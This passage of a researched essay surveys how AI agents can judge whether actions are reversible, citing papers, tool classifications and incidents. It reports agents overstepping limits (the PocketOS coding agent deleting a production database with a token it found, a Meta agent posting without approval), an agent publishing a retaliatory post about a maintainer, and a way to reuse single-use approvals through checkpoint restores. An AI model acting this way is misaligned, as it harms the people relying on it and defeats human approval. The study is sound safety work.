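In Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, an episode lasts at most 100 steps, and then the program resets everything. The agent sees the full state in all but one of the levels. Krakovna and colleagues also assume a no-op that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. A language-model agent has only rough substitutes for the reset, the full view of the state and the no-op.

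| In a gridworld | In a shell or a cloud account |
|---|---|
| A finite set of fully visible states | Partial views, such as a folder listing or a reply from a server |
| Known transitions | Documentation, and whatever the model learned in training |
| A reset after every episode | Backups, if somebody made them |
| A true no-op | Waiting, while charges and scheduled jobs continue |
| One actor | Colleagues, customers and other programs |
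| An exact test of whether two states are the same | A judgement about which differences matter |

The number of possible states is the easiest difference to calculate. In a level with 100 cells, an agent and one box can occupy at most 100 × 99 = 9,900 combinations of positions. A folder with n files, each either present or absent, has 2ⁿ possible states. Fourteen files give more states than the box level, 30 give about a billion, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. These counts ignore what the files contain, and a single one-kilobyte file can have 2⁸¹⁹² different contents.

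Having many states would matter less if the agent could practise. Krakovna and colleagues' agent starts by assuming that no state can be reached from any other, and adds a path whenever it observes a transition. It can learn this way because the program resets the level for each of 10,000 episodes, and because the same action in the same state always has the same result. A company would not let an agent delete its database thousands of times to learn which deletions it can undo. A language model does start with some general knowledge of what commands do, though.

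Doing nothing can also cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through a database transaction may still hold a lock that prevents colleagues from saving their work.

### Checking reversibility with a model of the system

System administrators had this problem before language-model agents did. In *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013) described the effects of each operation a cloud service offers and used the descriptions to check which ones an administrator can undo. Their program warns people before an irreversible operation. If a change is reversible, the program can plan a series of operations that restores the earlier state.

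The simplest check of this kind goes through every state in which someone could use the operation, so it runs into the 2ⁿ problem. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that avoids most of this problem. An action usually involves only a few facts about the world, so the method treats the other facts as unknown and uses a planning program to look for an undo plan that works whatever they turn out to be. The plan can include steps that look up a fact and branch on the answer.

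For each fact the action doesn't affect, the method adds three true-or-false variables to track whether that fact has its old value again. If an action affects one file out of 300, this adds 897 variables, compared with 2²⁹⁹ possible combinations of values for the other files. In one of the paper's examples, a satellite instrument loses its calibration whenever someone switches it on. To undo "switch off", the plan has to switch the instrument on, turn the satellite towards a calibration target and recalibrate. The plan first checks where the satellite is pointing, because that determines how it has to turn.

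The planners still struggled in some domains, but the main obstacle is giving the planner a correct description of every operation, rather than the number of states. Real operations have effects that are easy to leave out. For example, Daum and colleagues note that adding a second server to a database can require a restart, which may overwrite settings that the cloud service gives no way to restore.

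An undo may also work only some of the time, or cost too much. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) distinguishes actions that an agent might be able to undo from those it can always undo, and calculates a recovery budget for each. Its example is a shopping agent for which every action costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. When the agent tries to add an item to the cart, the item may be unavailable. Either way, the agent can get back to its previous state at a cost of 1.

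Placing an order is harder to undo. If the item hasn't shipped, the agent can cancel, search again and put the item back in the cart, at a cost of 3. If it has shipped, the cost is 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. But the total cost has no upper limit in either case, because the item may be unavailable each time the agent tries to add it again, and the agent would then have to repeat the search. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking an action if there is no acceptable guaranteed limit on the cost of undoing it. Their calculation assumes that the agent can see the whole state and knows every possible outcome of each action, which is rarely true of a cloud account.

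### Authority, deadlines and hidden facts

An agent that pushes a box to the right in a gridworld can also push it back. In an office, an agent could remove its own administrator rights with one command and then need a colleague to restore them. Waghmare and Sufi rate an action as "hard to recover" or worse if recovery depends on another person, no matter how quickly that person could do it.

A reversible action can also become irreversible over time, because backups expire. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to its *Backups* documentation page. Suppose an agent deletes some customer records and nobody notices for ten days. By then, every daily backup from before the deletion has expired. A weekly backup from before the deletion still exists, but it lacks everything since the deletion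 and may also lack up to a week of work from before it. After 89 days, no scheduled backup contains the records. The deletion can become permanent without any change to the database, so a description of the state has to include the age of each backup.

The same command can also be harmless or disastrous depending on facts the agent cannot see. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Abdelwahab, explains that until late April 2026, a customer who deleted a Railway volume (a virtual disk) from the website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Similar commands can also differ in whether they can be undone. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help after replacing a database volume by mistake, and the answer depended on whether the old volume had been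 deleted or wiped. Deleting it would have left 48 hours to restore it through an emailed link, but wiping it would not.

An agent can look up some of these facts before it acts, such as when the last backup ran or which service uses a volume. Other facts may not be recorded anywhere, like whether a colleague has kept a private copy of a file or already acted on a message.

### When are two states the same?

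A gridworld program can compare two states cell by cell. Outside a gridworld, no action can be undone down to the last atom, so "the same state" has to mean the same in the ways that matter. In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot whose fastest route runs through a shallow pool. On the way, it would kick over a bucket and spill water into the pool with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water.

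The same action, a robot emptying a bucket of water, can be easy, hard, or impossible to undo depending on why the water matters to people. If they only want a bucket of water, the robot can refill it from the pool. If an industrial process needs that exact balance of salts, restoring it will take a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath someone's husband took before he died, nothing can restore it.

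Almost any action could do permanent harm according to some possible set of values. If the robot avoided the bucket for that reason, it would have to avoid all such actions, and it would never do anything. Armstrong concludes that a measure of reversibility has to include some human preferences. It doesn't need all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small change.

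In the comments, Turner replied that AUP isn't about literal reversibility, and that an agent using it would walk around the bucket because kicking it over would affect how well the agent could pursue most goals. Another commenter, michaelcohen, suggested that AUP might handle the industrial case without any information about people. Losing the salt mixture would set back goals that need it by roughly the resources needed to remake it, so a mixture that takes more to remake would get more protection. This doesn't help with the bathwater, which would be useless for almost any randomly chosen goal. Krakovna agreed with Armstrong that a measure with no information about values could penalize kicking over a precious bucket and a worthless one equally. She thought an agent might infer the weights for different states from how people have arranged their surroundings, instead of learning them from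 human feedback.

Computers can copy files exactly, but restoring a file from a backup may still change its modification date. Most people wouldn't notice, but a program that processes every file changed since yesterday would process it again, and a lawyer might need the original date as evidence. In the shopping example, the cost of undoing an order depends on what the user wants back. If the item has to return to the cart, the cost has no upper limit. If the user only wants the money back, the agent can cancel the order at a cost of 1 or return the item at a cost of 10.

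Daum and colleagues also offer a looser test, in which the agent only has to be able to return to a state at least as good as the earlier one. In their planning problems, a state meets this standard if everything that was true before is true again, even if other things have also become true. In an office, restoring a confidential file would pass this test even if a second copy were now on a public website.

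### Rating the tools that agents use

Waghmare and Sufi tried to make these judgements in advance for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside services. Each tool has a draft class based on its most serious effect, and rules can change the class for particular uses. For example, a tool that can run any database command might get a lower class when it runs a simple query. A tool that the program doesn't recognise counts as irreversible unless a trusted description supports a lower class.

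The last column compares the draft labels with the 148 ratings from Sufi's AI-assisted review, of which 75 matched.

| Class | Suggested policy for the agent | Tools | Reviewed ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Act | 333 | 28 of 34 |
| R1, restorable | Act, then notify | 31 | 1 of 31 |
| R2, compensable | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 | 5 of 16 |
| R3, hard to recover | Ask every time | 39 | 11 of 33 |
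| R4, irreversible | Never act alone | 115 | 30 of 34 |

Agreement was high for tools that change nothing and tools whose effects are permanent, but almost absent for restorable tools. Sufi moved 15 of the 31 restorable tools to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Some disagreements came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery, whether outsiders might see the change and whether to allow for possible failures.

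The review doesn't show which labels are right. For 139 of the 148 tools, Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, approved ratings that the AI system had proposed in batches. At least one proposal wrongly rated a browser search tool as having no effect, even though the tool can write to a file. No independent reviewer has rated the tools. The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so this shows only that the program follows them.

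MCP lets tool developers attach hints, for example that a tool only reads data or that it may destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for the 481 tools where they could compare them with the registry. The classes differed for 118 tools, with the hint-based class more severe for 85 and less severe for 33. Ten tools with a read-only hint were labelled irreversible in the registry. All 13 tools labelled compensable in the registry differed, because no combination of hints means "compensable". If an agent had to ask permission for tools classed R2 or above, using the hints instead of the registry would change the decision for 61 tools. But the registry labels are drafts, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean that the hint is wrong.

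The recovery tests give firmer evidence because Waghmare and Sufi ran the tools and checked what they restored. They tested merging and restoring the whole saved copy, which erased later work. They also tested a program that restored a file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. The program never lost later work, but it left the agent's mistake in place whenever someone had since changed the file.

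A similar check in Git protected a contributor's newer commit, whereas a plain reset removed it from the branch. In another Git test, a file had one version in the staging area and a newer one on disk. The agent cleared the staging area, then tried to undo this by adding the file again, but that staged the newer version instead of restoring the older one.

In SQLite, a small database program, the obvious way to undo the creation of a table is to delete it. With one type of table, this left behind an empty internal table that had not existed before. In another test, someone added a row to the new table before the undo. Deleting the table also erased that row, but the database matched its starting state, so a check that only compared the database before and after would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

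SQLite's rollback command could not undo an edit to an existing row because the tool had already committed it. Writing the saved value back worked, even if someone had since changed another row. If someone had changed the same row, a conditional update left the newer value in place. Railway's restore procedure similarly protects later work by keeping the replaced volume, disconnected, in the customer's project, but someone still has to combine the two versions.

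Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often recovery works in general. They used artificial data on their own computers and made the edits one after another. Two people saving at the same moment could cause further problems.

A good classification might at least let an agent ask for permission less often. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by running their approval program on recordings of 2,158 runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the program would have requested approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simple rule that requests approval for everything except reads would have done so 1,895 times.

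The program did better against attacks. In 29 runs, an attacker's planted instructions had succeeded and the researchers could identify the resulting action. The program would have paused all 29 actions, while the simple rule would have paused 18. The program would have caught the other 11 only because it treated a request for a web page as a possible data leak. The researchers cannot tell from the recordings whether a person would have refused permission, or what the agent would have done next.

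### The PocketOS deletion

A widely reported incident involved several of these difficulties at once. PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental companies, kept its data on Railway. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the next day.

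The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, so it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent then sent one command, which identified the volume by its ID without specifying an environment, and the deletion took nine seconds.

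When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. It admitted that it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether staging and production shared the volume's ID. A language model's later explanation may not describe what led to its action, but this one fits the other evidence. According to Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, the volume had the same name in both environments. The agent's instructions also prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. The agent said it had broken this rule, although deleting a volume isn't a Git command.

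Crane and Railway disagree about how much the access token was to blame. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project, but conceded that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

Nobody at PocketOS had realised how hard the backups would be to locate. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so both disappeared together, and that the newest other copy was three months old. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume does delete its backups. Abdelwahab, however, wrote that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the website. Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer had set up backups. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

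Railway did restore the data, although more than 30 hours after the deletion it still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back, according to ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that the recovery took 30 minutes from the time he and Crane got in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab confirmed that the customer had all its data back.

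So whether the deletion was reversible depended on who was trying to reverse it. The agent had no way to undo it. Crane could restore only the three-month-old copy, and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway's staff could recover everything in half an hour, but PocketOS didn't know this for most of the weekend. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the deletion looked irreversible on Saturday but turned out to be hard to recover.

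The recovery could not undo everything that had happened in the meantime. On Saturday morning, people had come to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. By then PocketOS was also running on the old copy and filling in the missing data. If Railway had replaced that copy with Friday's database, it would have erased the weekend's work, as restoring the saved copies did in the file tests.

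Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay on website deletions to deletions through the API, and it now delays deleting backups too. If an agent sent the same command today, the customer would have two days to undo it.

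## What happens to reversibility when other people see and react?

An action becomes much harder to undo once other people notice it, because they form beliefs about it and act on those beliefs. For example, Railway restored PocketOS's data, but too late for the people who had already come to collect their cars.

### Artefacts, beliefs and later actions

We can divide the state of the world into three parts:

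W = (X, B, D)

X is the artefact the agent changed, such as a file or a web page. B is what other people believe, and D is what they have done since the change.

Suppose an agent that runs an online shop lowers a price from $80 to $8 by mistake and corrects it ten minutes later. If nobody visited the page, B and D never changed, so correcting X restored everything. But suppose a customer saw the low price, told two friends and cancelled an order at another shop. The agent can email an explanation, but the customer will then believe that the shop made a mistake, which they didn't believe before. Only the other shop can reinstate the cancelled order. The agent can restore X by itself, but it can only try to influence B and D. Waghmare and Sufi therefore rule out exact restoration once an outsider has seen, received or acted on a change.

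*Truthful AI* (2021) illustrates how false beliefs lead to harmful actions with the example of an insurer's AI that wrongly tells a patient their policy doesn't cover an effective treatment. A correction the next day would fix the belief, but the patient might already have turned down the treatment.

In 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a question on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval, according to The Information. A second employee followed the advice. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that, for nearly two hours, employees could then access company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. Deleting the post after the second employee had acted on it would have taken seconds, but would not have revoked the access.

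### A way back that depends on other people

A standard MDP has only one decision-maker, so reachability calculations count other people's choices as part of the transition probabilities, just like disk failures. If an agent emails a confidential file to a supplier, one way back is for the supplier to delete the message unread, but the agent can't do that itself and the supplier may not want to.

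A simple model can make such a path look much more reliable than it is. Suppose the supplier has a 5% chance of agreeing each time the agent asks. Without a discount, reachability is 1, because the agent can keep asking until the supplier agrees. With γ = 0.99, it is still

0.05 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.83

But someone who has refused ten times will probably refuse again. A more accurate model would include the supplier's memory and patience in the state, and the designer would need to know how both affect the answer.

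### Recalling an email

Suppose an agent tells 40 people by email that next week's conference is off, then discovers that it isn't and recalls the message five minutes later. Assume that the recall deletes every unopened copy, and that each recipient has a 0.1 chance of opening the message within five minutes, independently of the others. The chance that nobody has read it is

(1 − 0.1)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

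or about 1.5%. On average, four people will have read it. The table shows how this chance depends on the number of recipients and the delay, if people open the message at a constant rate.

| Recipients | Recall after 1 minute | After 5 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 73% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 21% |
| 40 | 43% | 1.5% | 0.0003% |

Real recipients don't open messages independently of one another. If there is a 20% chance that all 40 are in the same meeting and not reading messages, and each person's overall chance of opening the message within five minutes is still 0.1, the chance that nobody has read it by then rises to about 20%. An agent that can't see the recipients' calendars wouldn't know which figure to use.

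Forwarding creates copies that the recall may not reach. If one reader in ten forwards the message within the five minutes, there is a 33% chance of at least one forwarded copy. The agent can send a correction to the original 40 recipients, but it may not know who else needs one.

An agent's mistaken cancellation email can have effects even if nobody reads it. If one recipient's mail program automatically copies cancellations into a shared calendar, the calendar changes as soon as the email arrives, however quickly the agent recalls it. And if a reader cancels a hotel room, the hotel may sell it to someone else before the correction arrives. Holding the email for five minutes before delivery would work much better than recalling it five minutes afterwards, because neither people nor software can react to it until it arrives.

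### Rewarding an agent for what others can still do

One response is to measure the agent's effect on other people's prospects instead of its own. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, add a bonus when the agent finishes its task in a final state s′:

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward for its last step. Each V is a guess at the reward someone else could expect to earn starting from s′, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The weights α₁ and α₂, which Alamdari and colleagues call "caring coefficients", set how much the agent values its own reward and other people's. When all the future tasks belong to the agent itself, the formula reduces to Krakovna and colleagues' future-task bonus without a discount or a reference agent.

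Alamdari and colleagues compared the two bonuses in a small simulated kitchen, where one agent cooks and another uses the kitchen afterwards. The table gives the extra steps the first agent took and the effect on the second.

| Task | No bonus | Bonus for the agent's own future tasks | Bonus for the next agent's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0 steps; next agent can't finish | 1 step; no effect | 1 step; no effect |
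| Peanut | 0 steps; next agent can't finish | 1 step; next agent can't finish | 2 steps; no effect |
| Salt | 0 steps; next agent can't finish | 1 step; next agent needs 1 more | 1 step; no effect |
| Cookies | 0 steps; no effect | 1 step; saves next agent 2 | 1 step; saves next agent 2 |

In the salad task, the extra step is closing the fridge so the remaining food doesn't spoil. In the peanut task, the agent's behavior depends on whose abilities the bonus counts. The next cook has an allergy and needs a disinfected kitchen, but an agent without allergies that considers only its own future tasks cleans the kitchen without disinfecting it. In the salt task, a tall agent that plans for itself may put the salt on a shelf that a shorter agent takes longer to reach.

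The size of α₂ determines how many extra steps the agent will take to leave an object where more agents can reach it. In another test, the agent has to put a mailroom key in one of three places, which 40%, 80% or all of the five other agents can reach. It loses 1 point per step. With α₂ = 1, it uses the nearest place, which 40% can reach. With α₂ = 5, it moves the key to the 80% location, which adds 5 × 0.4 = 2 points to the bonus. It carries the key to the common area, where everyone can reach it, only when α₂ is 25.

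An agent can be too considerate. In a level where agents build boxes from materials, any positive α₂ led the first agent to return a shared key, which took little effort and helped the second agent a lot. At higher values, the first agent also carried materials for the second, and this extra work lowered their average reward.

*Be Considerate* assumes that the agent has a reasonable estimate of what others want and can do. Alamdari and colleagues warn that a wrong estimate could lead the agent to harm the people it is supposed to help. In the paper's setup, the other agents follow fixed policies and act only after the first agent has finished, so nobody watches it work or changes plans in response. One version of the bonus counts only losses compared with the starting state, which could again lead the agent to interfere if others were changing the kitchen at the same time.

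*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) likewise defines side effects by how they affect other agents' ability to act. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) proposed using their bonus for agents that pursue complex goals with little supervision, but ran no new experiments.

### Side effects on what people believe

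The considerate agent's bonus covers the future actions of others, but it assumes that they see the whole state. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, drop that assumption. They define an epistemic side effect as a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective didn't explicitly ask for. These effects include:

- **False beliefs.** If someone secretly eats the cake in your fridge, your belief that you will have it after dinner becomes false, although nobody has told you anything.
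- **Ignorance.** If someone changes your password, you no longer know how to get into your account.
- **Harmful true beliefs.** An assistant correctly tells Bob that the mall is open. Bob wrongly believes that an open mall would be safe, so he goes there during a pandemic and catches the disease.

The experiments again use a kitchen, but now a person comes in after the robot has left. The person can't see inside closed cupboards and didn't see what the robot did. The bonus therefore uses V(h, s), the reward the person can expect given the true state s and the history h of what they have observed. Two people with different histories may look for the same plate in different cupboards.

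Klassen and colleagues compared this robot with one that had no bonus and one whose bonus assumed that the person could see everything. The table shows how much reward the person lost because of each robot.

| Situation | Bonus allows for beliefs | No bonus | Bonus assumes full sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wants the dishes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Person wants the utensils | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person wants the dishes and checks only one cupboard | 0 | Never finishes | 0 |
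| Robot can knock over a wet-floor sign | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Robot can leave a cupboard of expired food open | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In the first three situations, the robot that accounted for the person's beliefs put everything back where the person expected to find it, losing 4 points by doing so. The robot that assumed the person could see everything put it all in one cupboard. That would have been convenient for someone who could see through the doors, but a person looking for the utensils went to the wrong cupboard first.

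The expired food example shows a weakness in the method. The robot protects the person by closing the cupboard, so the person never learns there is food inside. The bonus depends only on how well the person does, so it doesn't favour an honest warning over concealment. A robot could also earn the bonus by telling a helpful lie. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the formula cannot penalise false beliefs directly, which would require a model of those beliefs. They also point out that people accept some false beliefs, such as children's belief in the tooth fairy.

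Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible policies by hand, which would be impossible for a real office. They note that many formal models of belief assume people draw every logical conclusion from what they know, but real people forget things and hold contradictory beliefs. They suggest that a sufficiently advanced language model might predict what people would believe.

### How well can language models predict other people?

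*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can keep track of who knows what. In 160 simulated workplace scenarios, three to five agents each held private facts and had rules about whom they could tell. The overall score combined sharing the right facts, asking the right colleague, working quickly and keeping secrets. The best of six models, GPT-5, scored 62%. For the older GPT-4o, a method that focused on other agents' beliefs cut the rate of serious privacy violations from 9.9% to 2.7%. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

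A model that protects a secret in one form may still reveal it in another. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number but then forwarded the whole email thread that contained it.

In *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict several possible reactions to a message before the agent sends it. To make the training data, they saved a simulated conversation, repeated the same action 50 times from the saved point and grouped the replies. The model learned to predict the groups, their probabilities and what each would lead to.

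In one example, a seller can ask for $90, which the buyer accepts with probability 0.6, or $80, which the buyer accepts with probability 0.9. The expected revenue is 0.6 × $90 = $54 if the seller asks for $90 and 0.9 × $80 = $72 if the seller asks for $80. A model that predicted only the most likely reply would expect the buyer to accept either price, so it would choose $90. An agent that predicted the probability of each reply could also notice when an email has a small chance of setting off something it couldn't reverse.

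The model had the best average result on 13 of 15 measures, including in two environments that it hadn't trained on. However, the other parties in these tests were language models, which may be easier to predict than people. A real conversation also can't be reset to the same moment and retried 50 times.

### People who expect a reversal

People who know that an agent often reverses its actions will respond to it differently, an effect that the considerate agent's fixed-policy assumption also leaves out.

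Suppose an agent sends notices about schedule changes. A colleague who acts on a notice at once gains 10 if it stands and loses 30 if the agent withdraws it. If the agent withdraws a share q of its notices, the expected gain from acting at once is

10(1 − q) − 30q = 10 − 40q

Acting on a notice at once is worth 6 to colleagues if the agent withdraws 10% of its notices, but −2 if it withdraws 30%, so at the higher rate they would do better to wait. The agent can still withdraw any notice, but its notices have become much less useful. If the agent learned its model of people's behaviour when it rarely withdrew anything, that model would also be wrong by then.

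People may protect themselves, for example by saving their own copies of anything the agent might change. A later deletion would leave those copies in place. People may also become careless if they think someone can undo any mistake.

Trust is part of B, so restoring the data doesn't restore trust. Suppose a colleague estimates the agent's reliability as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), a standard rule for small samples. After 20 successful tasks, the estimate is 21/22, or about 95%. The agent then deletes a file and restores it perfectly. If the colleague still counts this as a failure, the estimate falls to 21/23, or about 91%. The agent needs another 21 successes in a row to bring the estimate back to 21/22.

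### A restored agent in an unrestored world

Many agent programs save checkpoints so that the agent can return to an earlier point after an error. Restoring a checkpoint rolls back the agent's context but not the emails and payments it has already sent, so the agent continues as though it had never sent them.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pays Bob $500 and then crashes. The program restores a checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays again. Banks can usually catch the duplicate because each request has a reference number, and the bank ignores a second request with the same number. This works for ordinary software, which repeats the request exactly. But a language model writes the request again and may generate a new number, in which case the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob gets $1,000.

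In tests with a simulated bank, all 10 restored runs produced a duplicate payment, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of similar problems in every one, including emails sent twice. None guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

Permissions can come back in the same way. After an agent uses a manager's single-use approval, restoring an earlier checkpoint can put the approval back in the agent's context as though it were unused. In the experiments, a service that kept its own record of used approvals rejected the reused approval, while one without such a record accepted it. Someone who knows about this weakness could deliberately exploit the undo feature to reuse an approval.

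Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint. When a restored agent attempts an action, a language model would compare it with the log. If the action matches one that already happened, the agent would receive the old result without repeating the action. If the action differs in substance, for example because it has a new recipient, the system would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. They had not yet built this system, and they note that the model's comparisons could be wrong. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends this work by testing how five frameworks resume after an interruption and supplying a repair.

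A log of this kind corrects only the agent's memory. It could show that the agent emailed 40 people about the conference, but not who read the message or changed their plans.

### A public post that outlasted the agent

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the change. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about him, as Willison (2026) reported. In the post, the agent accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

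The agent in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* published its 1,100-word post about Shambaugh eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. Shambaugh thought this was good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, although its operator might have told it to hit back at people who got in its way. The person it attacked also did the work of repairing the damage to their reputation. Shambaugh spent hours that same day writing a public reply, and thought it had worked for the time being.

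Deleting things afterwards did little to help. The news site Ars Technica covered the incident in an article containing fake quotations from Shambaugh that a reporter had generated with AI, then took the article down. Anyone can still read an archived version, which is linked in an earlier post by Shambaugh copied on Longterm Wiki. Ars Technica first said that the story hadn't met its standards, which some readers took to mean that the facts about the agent were wrong. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the full text and explain the error.

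The operator later came forward and deleted the machines the agent ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). That stopped the agent from posting again but could not change what people had already read about Shambaugh.

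## Can an agent learn what is irreversible without first making the mistake?

Most people know without trying it that a public accusation is hard to take back, but an agent that learned only from its own actions would have to publish accusations to find out. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the agent can choose only once and has no evidence beforehand about which action is which.

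An agent can therefore avoid the first mistake only if it gets information from another source, such as recordings of what others did, a person it can ask, the text it was trained on or a simulation. Recordings of irreversible actions are hard to collect because each one usually means that somebody lost something. A live email or bank account cannot be reset, so nobody can repeat an action there to see what else might have happened. The recordings are also ambiguous. If a company's logs show that nobody ever restored a deleted project, restoring it may have been impossible, or nobody may have wanted it back.

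### Learning from the order of events

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, found a way to learn which changes are irreversible from unlabelled recordings, using the fact that such changes happen in only one order. Google Research gives the example of a glass that falls from a table and shatters. A rubber ball, by contrast, bounces back up, so it is at table height both before and after it touches the floor. If we pick two random moments, one with the object at table height and one with it on the floor, the table-height moment comes first every time for the glass but only about half the time for the ball.

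The method has four steps:

1. Record an agent's interactions with its environment. The recordings don't need rewards or labels.
2. Pick pairs of observations that are no more than a fixed number of steps apart, and shuffle each pair. Observations that are further apart are usually either trivial or impossible to put in order.
3. Train a neural network to predict which observation came first. The timestamps supply the correct answers.
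4. Treat a change as irreversible if the network's confidence in the order is above a chosen threshold.

An agent can use these predictions in two ways. In reversibility-aware exploration, it loses a fixed amount of reward for each action that looks irreversible, but can still take the action if the benefit is large enough. In reversibility-aware control, a filter rejects any action that looks irreversible, and the agent must choose again until it picks one that looks reversible.

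Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the exploration penalty in a simulated field called Turf, where grass turns brown if the agent walks on it. The agent loses no reward for damaging the grass. An ordinary agent usually took the shortest route and spoiled some of the grass, while an agent with the penalty stayed on the path and spoiled none.

They tested the filter on Cartpole, a task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. An attempt normally ends after 200 steps, but they extended the limit to 50,000. Standard agents typically lasted fewer than 3,000 steps. With a well-chosen threshold, an agent that picked its actions at random lasted all 50,000, because the filter rejected every action likely to make the pole fall. But the filter could learn to recognize a fall only from recordings in which poles fell. Falls in a simulator are harmless, but a filter for database deletions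 would have to learn from recordings in which databases were lost.

Sokoban is a harder test. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck. Only about 1% of actions are irreversible, so a classifier could be about 99% accurate by calling every action reversible. Many reversible actions also take a long series of moves to undo. With the exploration penalty, the agent still got stuck less often and scored higher on a set of 1,000 levels. Google Research estimates that about half of all Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible action, for example because a target is next to a wall. A filter that blocked every irreversible action would make those levels impossible. The agent with the penalty solved virtually all the levels, so it must have taken irreversible actions when it needed to.

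The order of events also depends on people's habits. Suppose ten recordings each show a file at three moments. The file is in an inbox at the first moment, in an archive at the second after someone moves it, and either still in the archive or back in the inbox at the third. Each recording then contains two pairs of observations that include one of each folder, for a total of 20 pairs.

| Recordings in which someone moved the file back | Pairs with the inbox first |
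|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 100% |
| 1 of 10 | 95% |
| 5 of 10 | 75% |
| 10 of 10 | 50% |

With a 90% threshold, archiving would count as irreversible in the first two rows, even though anyone could have moved the file back at any time. If nobody ever does, archiving a file looks exactly like deleting it.

Mistaking an irreversible action for a reversible one is more dangerous than the opposite error. If the recordings contain only file names, a deleted report seems to return when someone later creates an empty file with the same name. The deletion then looks reversible, although the report's contents are gone.

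*Learning to Undo* also criticises the method's short window, which can miss a way back that takes many steps, and its single threshold for the whole environment, which may suit some states and not others. The paper's own method combines its count of the agent's returns with an operation that rolls the environment back, but a live account usually has no such operation.

### Asking people for labels

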